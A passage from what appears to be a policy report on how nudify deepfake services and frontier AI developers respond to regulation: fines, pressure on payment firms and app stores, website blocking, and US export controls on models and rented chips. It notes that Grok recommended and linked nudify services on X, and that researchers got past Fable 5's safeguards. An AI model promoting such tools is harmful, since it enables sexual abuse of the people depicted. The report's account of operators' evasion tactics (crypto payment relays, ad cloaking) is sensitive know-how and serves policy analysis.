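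The chance of collecting a fine is the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose an authority has a 50% chance of identifying an operator, a 60% chance of serving it, a 90% chance of then winning and a 10% chance of collecting. These figures are invented, but they give a 2.7% chance of getting any money (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1). With a maximum fine of €350,000, the expected penalty (pF in the cost condition) is about €9,500. Doubling the fine would raise it to about €19,000. If the operator had assets in Europe, collection might succeed 80% of the time, and the expected penalty under the original fine would be about €76,000.

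Criminal law gives a government another way to put pressure on an operator, who may travel to the country even if the company keeps its money elsewhere. Anthony Rotondo, who posted fake nudes of Australian women on MrDeepFakes, told the eSafety Commissioner that its removal order meant nothing to someone living abroad. Police arrested him after he flew to Australia, and in 2025 the Federal Court fined him A$343,500. He was a user rather than an operator, but an operator runs the same risk by visiting or moving to a country that has issued a warrant. Extradition is less likely to help, since many states refuse to hand over their own citizens.

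### When the operator's government objects

A foreign government can also oppose the order. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States, and in 2001 the judge agreed on free-speech grounds. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006 without settling that question. In 2010 Congress barred American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free-speech protections.

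The same dispute has arisen over Britain's Online Safety Act. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American forum 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that the regulator's demands violated Americans' constitutional rights.

The American government has also objected to foreign enforcement. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned large technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy the EU or Britain. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Act, and on four campaigners.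 One of them runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later published an estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had produced. Visa bans don't cancel a European fine, but they raise the personal risk for officials who impose the next one.

Courts can also limit an order's reach without any pressure from abroad. In 2024 Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid them from Australians but kept them visible elsewhere, and the regulator asked for a worldwide block. The Federal Court granted one temporarily but refused to keep it in place. The judge thought that other countries would probably ignore a ruling about what their own residents could see, and the regulator dropped the case.

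American resistance to foreign enforcement matters less for nudify services than for forums and social networks, because the disputes over 4chan and X are mostly about speech that American law protects. Louk describes fake intimate images as one of the few political issues on which Americans in both parties agree, and Shultz and colleagues note that American rules now require platforms to remove them within 48 hours. A nudify operator in Florida would get little support from the federal government. The US still wouldn't collect a European fine from the operator, but an American prosecutor or city attorney could bring a case under American law, as San Francisco did.

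The government where an operator is based can usually do more than foreign regulators can. Australia's warning got three services withdrawn from its small market, but their provider remained in Britain. British police could enforce Britain's new offence of supplying nudify tools there without serving papers abroad or needing recognition from a foreign court. Operators in Belarus or the Seychelles are harder to reach unless those governments decide to pursue a foreign victim's complaint.

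## Does pressure on hosts, payment firms and app stores work better?

An operator in Minsk can ignore a European fine, but Apple, Visa and Cloudflare can't, because they have staff, assets and customers in Europe. Nudify services need companies like these to reach users and collect money, so governments and campaigners have asked such companies to stop serving them. The effect depends on what the operator loses and how quickly it can find a replacement.

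### App stores

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, counted 55 apps in Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress a woman in a photo. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that the apps had more than 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million, part of which went to Google and Apple. That is about 17 cents a download, so most people who installed one probably never paid, and many may have wanted an ordinary photo editor.

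Apple and Google removed dozens of nudify apps after press coverage. ISD still found such apps easily in both stores in March 2026, but the same search terms returned none in June. But in July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026), eight in Apple's store and five in Google's (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). Apple then removed several of them (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026).

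The stores had probably removed apps advertised with words such as "nudify" and missed others that did the same thing but had blander descriptions. ISD warns that face-swap and clothes-changing apps are hard to catch by keyword.

App stores can also put pressure on companies far larger than a nudify operator. According to Ding and colleagues, NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok over sexualised deepfakes. Such a threat works on any company that wants iPhone users, wherever it is based. It has little effect on a service that runs as a website, and people can install some apps without a store. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* reports that Patane, an analyst at Graphika, found YouTube tutorials for downloading modified "Undress AI" apps from other sites.

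### Card payments that end in cryptocurrency

ISD's automated check of 181 nudify sites found references to Square on 39, Stripe on 27, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. These counts cover names, logos and code on a page, so they don't prove that a site had a working account with the firm. The Square count could also include sites that use the word only to describe the shape of an image. ISD found no evidence that the payment firms knew what these sites sold.

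When analysts followed the payment pages of 28 busier sites by hand, they found that some card buttons led to cryptocurrency. A purchase of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The customer presses a button marked "pay by card" and sees a familiar checkout page.
2. An intermediary charges the card and converts the money into cryptocurrency.
3. The intermediary sends the cryptocurrency to the operator's digital wallet.
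4. The operator adds credits to the customer's account.

The card company deals with the intermediary, so it has trouble identifying the nudify site behind the payment and cutting it off.

At least four of the 28 sites also took Telegram Stars, the messaging app's own currency, as did most of the Telegram bots that make these images. Customers buy Stars through Apple or Google and spend them inside Telegram without giving the bot any card details. Apple and Google ban nudify apps from their stores, yet their payment systems help fund the bots. The two companies could press Telegram to act, because it needs both stores to reach phone users.

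One site with more than a million visitors a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies. It also used a public Google form to recruit "dealers", who would take payments on their personal Venmo, Cash App or Revolut accounts and forward the money, and it advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for this. The operator probably wouldn't pay people to do this if it could easily get ordinary card processing, so payment firms' rules do seem to impose a cost.

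Researchers have not measured how many customers give up when they can't pay by card. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that earlier studies of payment and advertising bans mostly found limited deterrence, and gives the example of Civitai, which turned to cryptocurrency after a mainstream payment processor dropped it. Withdrawing payment services also doesn't affect free use. Kaylee Williams, a doctoral student at Columbia University, studied 29 undressing apps and found that 26 offered a free trial or free tier (Bernard, *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps*, 2025).

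In 2025, 47 American state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay. They asked the companies to actively look for sellers of deepfake tools, as well as refuse service to those that others reported.

### Search and advertising

SimilarWeb's estimates for the ten largest nudify sites show how much traffic each kind of intermediary could affect.

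| How visitors arrived | Visits, December 2025 to February 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 84.5 million | 52% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 4% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 3% |

Removing every advertisement and social media link would therefore reduce visits to these sites by about 6% at first. Removing the sites from search results as well would bring the loss to about 31%, far below the 85% at which complying became worthwhile for the hypothetical service with a banned product.

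The table understates the long-term effect, because people who type in a site's address first had to learn it somewhere. If a fifth of a site's regular visitors left each month and nobody replaced them, about a quarter would remain after six months (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). However, "direct" visits can also include links opened in private messages, which search engines and advertisers don't control.

ISD found links to nudify apps on the first page of results at Google, Bing and Yahoo. Many were "best app" lists, including one on a website about crochet. All six chatbots that ISD tested, including Grok, refused to supply a similar list. However, Patane found Grok recommending nudify services and linking to them in replies on X.

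Search results can also outlast the sites they link to. Authorities seized the deepfake site CFAKE in June 2026, but when Shultz and colleagues searched for members of the European Parliament in late September, Google still returned CFAKE results for ten of them.

Advertisers adapt quickly. ISD found that operators had posted identical advertisements for one nudify tool more than 600 times on Facebook and Instagram in Britain between April and July 2025, although Meta prohibits them. Patane tracked how such services advertised between August 2025 and March 2026. Their Facebook advertisements had mostly replaced words like "undress" with "spicy" or "naughty", and used pictures with blurred patches or black boxes. The links led to harmless-looking addresses that redirected to the real service. Some of the sites contained code for "cloaking", which shows an innocent page to automated checkers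 and the real one to people.

On X, a network of about 45,000 accounts posted more than 74,000 messages promoting a single service over 11 months. Because each account posted fewer than two messages on average, banning accounts after they posted would achieve little. Blocking the promoted address would do more, until the operator switched to a new one.

Affiliates do much of the advertising for a commission. One service claims to have paid them $2.6 million, at up to 40% of the sales they brought in. If that is true, those sales came to at least $6.5 million, but Patane could not verify the claim. Affiliates had also planted promotional PDFs on the websites of Harvard Business School and several American state agencies, because search engines tend to trust such sites.

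### When a supplier withdraws

A registrar, a CDN and a host control different things. If a registrar cancels a domain, the address regular visitors use stops working and the site loses its place in search results, but the operator can put the same site at a new address. If a CDN drops a site, the site is exposed to attack and its server's location may be revealed, until the operator signs up with a competitor. If a host drops a site, it goes offline, and the files may be lost too if the operator has no backup.

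Sites that publish AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery depend on a few large suppliers, much as nudify sites do. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale checked 400 web addresses in early 2026 and found 88 sites hosting such imagery. According to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026), 38 of the 88 were dedicated to it. The researchers called on the main suppliers to stop serving such sites. Google replied that it could not investigate without the specific domains, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026).

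MrDeepFakes is the best-known site to close after losing a supplier. On 5 May 2025 the site announced on its homepage that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that lost data made it impossible to continue, as NHPR reported in *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The notice added that the site would not relaunch. 404 Media wrote in *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* that nobody has established which supplier withdrew or why. The data loss may have mattered more than the supplier's withdrawal, because an operator with a good backup could have moved to another host.

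The site itself resulted from an earlier closure. It opened in February 2018, eight days after Reddit removed its deepfakes forum, according to *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (2023).

### Where the activity went

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the closure of MrDeepFakes reduced the sharing of sexual deepfakes elsewhere. A week before the site closed, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. The researchers treated the two events as one shock and counted weekly posts on 4chan and two forums, which they left unnamed to avoid sending visitors there.

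They used synthetic controls, as Lang and colleagues did in their study of age-check laws, but built them from the same site's other pornography sections. The estimates are averages over 23 weeks.

| Section | Estimated change per week |
|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more posts, 111 more newly active contributors |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 more posts, 11 more newly active contributors |
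| Website B, "Fakes" and "Celebrities" | No significant change in posts |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked for a sexual fake. The 4chan result is the weakest statistically because there were too few comparison sections for it to pass the usual significance test.

The researchers conclude that the shock mainly displaced activity. It clearly did not reduce activity on these sites, but displacement doesn't seem to explain all of Website A's growth. Over 23 weeks, the site gained about 2,500 more newly active contributors than expected. Only 1,880 people had ever posted on MrDeepFakes, too few to explain the whole increase even allowing for people counted twice. AI tools were probably attracting new people anyway, and a comparison with ordinary pornography can't separate that growth from displacement. Website A's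 increase also began in March, before either event.

A 2018 precedent is closer to regulatory arbitrage. Two large sex-advertising sites closed within two weeks of Congress passing the anti-trafficking laws FOSTA and SESTA. Within months, advertisements and visits rose significantly at sites outside American jurisdiction, according to research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite.

Only some banned models move to another site. After Civitai banned models that reproduce real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, according to Ding and colleagues. That is perhaps one in seven of the nearly 35,000 such models that researchers had counted. Others may survive on private computers, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that platforms cannot remove those copies.

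### Blocking by internet providers

Internet providers can block their customers' access to a site without help from its owner or suppliers. The most useful measurements come from Britain, where courts ordered providers to block film and music piracy sites. Economists at Carnegie Mellon University found that blocking one large site in 2012 achieved little, because its users moved to other piracy sites. When providers blocked 53 sites at once in 2014, visits to those sites fell by about 90% and use of unblocked piracy sites did not rise. Total piracy among the affected users fell by 22%.

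Courts could apply the same lesson to nudify sites by blocking many of them together, along with their spare addresses. Determined users might try harder to get round these blocks than pirates did, because pirates could switch to Netflix and there is no lawful substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. They can do so with VPNs, which many Americans have used to keep visiting Pornhub.

Blocks can also affect the wrong sites. Blocking a domain name affects only that site, but blocking an IP address may cut off every CDN customer that shares it. In August 2022, Austrian providers blocked 11 Cloudflare addresses in a copyright case, which made thousands of unrelated websites unreachable.

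### What the law can require

| Legal tool | Who has to act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU information requests under the Digital Services Act, sent on 2 December 2026 | Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta | The companies must answer, but a request doesn't order them to remove anything |
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty in effect since May 2026 | Platforms that host users' posts | Someone has to report each image |
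| UK Online Safety Act, service restriction orders | Payment firms, advertising services and search engines | A court must approve, and the breach must be continuing |
| UK Online Safety Act, access restriction orders | Internet providers and app stores | The same |

The European Commission asked the four services whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. If the answers are poor, it can open proceedings and eventually fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

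The Take It Down Act gives a platform 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the deadline. The duty applies after someone has published an image, and doesn't cover the tool that made the image or the firm that took the payment. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence of removals on the sites they studied, but their data end in September 2025, eight months before the duty began. State laws leave a similar gap, since only five of the 63 that Ding and colleagues read explicitly target technology companies. Minnesota has since banned people from running nudify services.

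British orders reach further along the supply chain, but ISD is unsure whether they could cover cryptocurrency firms. App stores can receive these orders but, unlike social networks and search engines, don't have to assess the risk of illegal content. ISD wants ministers to extend that duty to them.

Shultz and colleagues propose that the EU require app stores, payment firms, hosts and registrars to check what their customers do. They also want search engines to drop every result for a domain once authorities seize it. To back up the checks, they suggest a "failure to prevent" offence, modelled on British law. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. The model would need adapting, because a nudify site is a registrar's customer and doesn't act on the registrar's behalf.

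### Mistakes, private judges and quick moves

A company that earns a few dollars a month from each customer and faces a penalty for serving an illegal site has a strong incentive to drop doubtful customers. In July 2025 the game marketplace itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including lawful ones, after payment firms raised concerns about some of them. A strict rule on nudify tools could similarly lead companies to remove ordinary photo editors. Allowing appeals and holding companies liable only if they ignore a specific notice would reduce such errors, but requiring notices would also slow enforcement.

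Some people object to private companies making these decisions. When Cloudflare dropped a neo-Nazi site in 2017, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that nobody should have that power. The objection is weaker for nudify services than for political speech, because the EU has defined and banned the product. A regulator could decide which sites break the law and send suppliers a list, which would also address Google's complaint that it had no domains to investigate. A British court order already works roughly this way.

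Operators can also move to new suppliers. Cloudflare and other firms withdrew from the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson found that the forum was interrupted for several weeks, but then the campaign lost momentum and users returned. ISD expects nudify sites to move just as easily, and says suppliers would have to act together and sustain their efforts.

Combined pressure could still make the business unprofitable even if no single measure does. The invented service has a yearly revenue of 1, a moving cost of 0.05 and an expected penalty of 0.1. Suppose that losing search, advertising and social media removes 31% of its visits, and that sales fall in proportion. If half the remaining customers give up when they can't pay by card, revenue falls to about 0.34, and the service still makes a profit of 0.19. If registrars and hosts then force it to move so often that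 its moving cost rises to 0.25, it makes a small loss.

That calculation applies only to services that need customers. ISD found 4chan users sharing guides to free image models that they run on their own computers, without paying anyone or relying on a company that could cut them off.

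## Can developers of the most capable models move to escape rules?

Frontier developers make models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Unlike the 4chan users who run image models at home, they need scarce chips, huge data centres, investors and large business customers, and governments can regulate most of these. But frontier developers also bring a country investment and prestige, so ministers tend to listen when one hints that it might leave.

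### What moving would cost

The cost condition (C > qR + M + pF) holds when the cost of complying exceeds the sum of the revenue lost to blocking, the cost of moving and the expected penalty.

| Feature of frontier developers | Term it raises | Effect on the gain from moving |
|---|---|---|
| There are only a few of them | p | Lowers it, because a regulator can watch each one |
| They use very large data centres | M | Lowers it, though less for developers that rent |
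| Their chips come from a few suppliers | M | Lowers it, because the US can refuse an export licence |
| Their owners are known | p and F | Lowers it, because courts can find people and assets |
| Much of their revenue comes from large regulated markets | qR | Lowers it most |

Two of these obstacles are weaker than they look. A government that fears losing one of only a few developers may soften a rule to keep it. Nudify sites have no such leverage. And although data centres don't move, a developer that adds capacity every year can put the next one abroad. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that developers often rent large-scale computing because it is so expensive to build. A developer that rents can do its next training run in another country without moving its head office, staff or customers.

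In an example with invented figures, a developer earns $10 billion a year in a country. Blocking its service would remove 80% of that revenue, because banks and hospitals don't buy software through a VPN. Moving would cost $1 billion a year, and the expected penalty is $0.2 billion. Defying a rule based on users' location would therefore be more profitable than complying only if complying cost more than $9.2 billion a year, or 92% of the revenue.

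If the rule covers only models trained on the country's territory, the condition for moving simplifies to C > M, where M is now the cost of moving a training run. For a tenant, that may be a small fraction of the $1 billion. A costly rule on training could therefore push training abroad even though the company itself would never leave.

### The warnings

OpenAI has warned more than once that regulation could drive AI companies or workers away. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing in part that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill covered any developer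 doing business in California, wherever the developer was based. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

In its March 2025 advice to the White House on a national AI plan, OpenAI listed the "regulatory arbitrage" that American states were creating by passing their own AI laws as one of China's advantages. The fear is that state rules slow American companies while Chinese rivals, which the rules barely affect, catch up and take their customers. This could happen without any company moving, so a count of companies leaving California would not detect it.

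In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this line of thought the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it on both sides of the Pacific. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A few months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law.

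Abiri argues that deregulating to gain a lead over other countries makes sense only if three assumptions hold: the lead lasts, regulation slows developers substantially, and being ahead makes the country safer. Abiri disputes the first by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets.

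The shrinking gap can support either side. A rule that delays a developer by three months matters more when its rival is four months behind than when it is two years behind. Abiri argues that so short a lead isn't worth a permanent loss of safety rules, but that judgment will not persuade someone who thinks a few months could be decisive. Abiri also notes that much of the research on the cost of regulation concerns environmental rules, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. That finding may not apply to AI, because a rented training run is easier to move than a steelworks.

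Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) also think the US could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, and give China and European states as examples.

### Have state laws moved anyone?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first real test of the claim. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar aims and take effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois law will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

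All three laws apply to large developers based on their size and activity. A company that moved its head office from San Francisco to Austin would keep its duties under California's SB 53 unless it also stopped doing business in the state. SB 53 is also cheap to obey because writing a framework costs little, although the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties.

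So there is little reason to expect many developers to move. Bertuzzi and Miller still placed most of the leading AI companies in California in 2026, which is consistent with this, although a company could keep its headquarters there and expand elsewhere. The closest case to a relocation is SpaceX, which is now responsible for Grok. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that it would move its headquarters from California to Texas, but he was protesting against a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity, more than a year before SB 53 passed.

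Only one of the three laws has taken effect, and eleven months is a short time for a large company to move. A stricter law, such as one requiring a licence before each training run, could produce a different result.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The US government showed its power over a frontier developer much more harshly in June 2026, just after Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

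| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to deny them to foreigners; Anthropic withdraws them from everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that export controls now applied to the two models everywhere outside the United States and to all foreign persons inside it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

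Anthropic suspended both models for all users, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. X could geoblock Britain by internet address in January because the British rule depended on where users were, but an address doesn't show whether a user is a citizen.

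The government issued the order in response to a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the order was unjustified because the technique exposed only minor weaknesses that less capable models on the market could also find.

### Is using a model an export?

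Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which allows its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein thought there was a plausible legal framework for such a restriction.

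After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Commerce had also cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

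The deeper problem is whether using a model counts as a "release" of technology. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Someone who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

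Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Enough access could amount to taking some of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the rules still exempt giving object code to a foreigner in the United States. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify controls on those answers more easily than a ban on the whole model.

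Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. In his second letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick stated that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also agreed to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report serious misuse quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says these commitments partly continue existing work, so it isn't clear how much the government gained in return for lifting the order.

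### What a home government can do

Anthropic withdrew its model from every country within hours of a single letter, while most of the largest nudify sites stayed open after the EU banned them. Anthropic could switch the model off because it runs it on computers that it owns or rents, and it had strong reasons to do so because its headquarters, staff and bank accounts are in the United States.

Using servers abroad would not have protected the developer, because the order applied to the company and its model wherever the model was hosted. Leaving the country before the order might have, but the developer would have had to take the model's weights with it. Both legal analyses consider weights the part of a model that export law fits best. BIS could probably have stopped the move, because it can write to a company at any time. Beijing used a similar power when it undid the sale of Manus after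 the company had moved to Singapore.

An order like this also gives developers and customers a reason to avoid American jurisdiction. A new developer, with no weights to export yet, could consider the risk when choosing where to start up. Foreign customers can avoid American jurisdiction more easily, by choosing a model from another country or running an open-weight one themselves. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not read the incident as a deliberate "kill switch" against them or any other ally. That seems right about the motive, since the order shut out Americans' foreign colleagues as well as Europeans. But a business that lost the model for nearly three weeks has reason to want an alternative, whatever Washington intended.

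The government has not treated every developer this way. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Rozenshtein wrote that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and called for Congress to set standards and a defined process. The companies can plan around a published rule much more easily than a government letter that may or may not arrive.

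### Renting chips that a company may not buy

Frontier developers do use one form of regulatory arbitrage on a large scale to get computing power. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years those rules mostly depended on where a chip went and who bought it, so a Chinese company could use a chip in Indonesia over the internet without buying or importing it.

Chinese developers can move only their computing offshore while the company and staff stay in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, gives several examples. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

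These deals were often lawful. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to give BIS authority over remote access. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a policy institute, supports closing the gap but finds that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Another bill, introduced on 26 June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, accused adversaries of "renting what they can't buy", according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

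BIS also tightened its existing rules. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. Applicants must show that the buyer will screen remote users, and must list any who are in, or have a parent company in, eight places including China, Russia and Iran. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters also need a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China.

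### The November 2026 rule

The main response came into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule regulates the supply of chips to data centres that rent out computing, which avoids the question of whether renting is an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence to supply chips that they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

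"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. A Blackwell chip scores well over twice as much, so INF Tech's reported 2,300 chips total about seven times the threshold.

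Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between two of their buildings, because the rule counts linked data centres together. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. That might work for inference, where computers can answer requests independently, but a large training run needs its chips on a fast shared network.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat works because operators want the next generation of chips, so it is much weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

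Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule treats as high risk for diversion. Buyers there with American headquarters are exempt, subject to regular reporting, which should steer new data centres in those countries towards American owners. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The US Commerce Department may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions.

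The interim rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of past rentals are contestable. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had declined to enforce since May 2025. The removed parts include the export category for model weights, so the general rules now control rented chips more explicitly than they control the models companies train on them.

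Because the rule depends on where a company is headquartered, companies have a reason to move their headquarters. A Chinese start-up that relocates its parent company to Singapore could fall outside the rule, while a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese parent would not. American pressure already seems to have influenced Manus's move. BIS will have to decide when such a company has really left China.

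### Cloud companies as regulators

Data-centre operators now have to know who their large customers are, which is close to a role that Heim and colleagues proposed for them in 2024. Governments already use private companies in this way. Banks check customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers and refuse to carry some of them. Heim and colleagues suggested that companies selling large amounts of computing could do four similar jobs:

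- protect the models and data on their machines from theft;
- keep records of who uses how much computing;
- verify customers' identities and some facts about their work;
- cut off customers that break the rules.

The proposal relies on information that the companies mostly have already. Bills show how much computing a customer bought, and basic data on how the chips are running can help distinguish a training run from inference. A provider could therefore notice, without reading a customer's code, that the customer had passed a legal threshold for training. It could not confirm what data went into the model or whether the customer had run a required safety test. Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to very large workloads, costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so ordinary customers would notice little.

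When they wrote, the United States was beginning to take this approach. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule brings back customer checks, but only to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and it does not require checks on whether a model is safe.

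Cloud companies have conflicts of interest as inspectors, since some run their own AI laboratories and others own stakes in their customers. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, and Amazon's researchers wrote the report that led to the June order. They found the problem by testing the model, which any skilled customer could have done, so the case is not evidence that monitoring workloads works. It does show that a developer can lose its product within days because of a supplier's findings, and a supplier could be tempted to use that power against a competitor.

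Heim and colleagues worried most that customers would go elsewhere. If only American providers checked their customers, developers who disliked the checks could rent from providers in countries with weaker oversight, and foreign governments might hesitate to buy from American companies that report to Washington. Heim and colleagues concluded that the scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it.

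American control over chips makes that migration harder for now. A provider in Malaysia or Brazil that wants Nvidia's best hardware needs American permission unless it has an American owner, and Washington could make customer checks a condition of the licence. It has much less control over Chinese providers running Chinese chips. Heim and colleagues count Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the world's largest computing companies, and a developer trying to avoid American supervision could become their customer.

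## What changes when a capability becomes cheap enough to host anywhere?

Commerce could stop Fable with a letter because Anthropic ran the model itself. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer can't switch the copies off. Image generation went through this change between 2019 and 2022, and today's nudify services are one result.

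### From DeepNude to nudify websites

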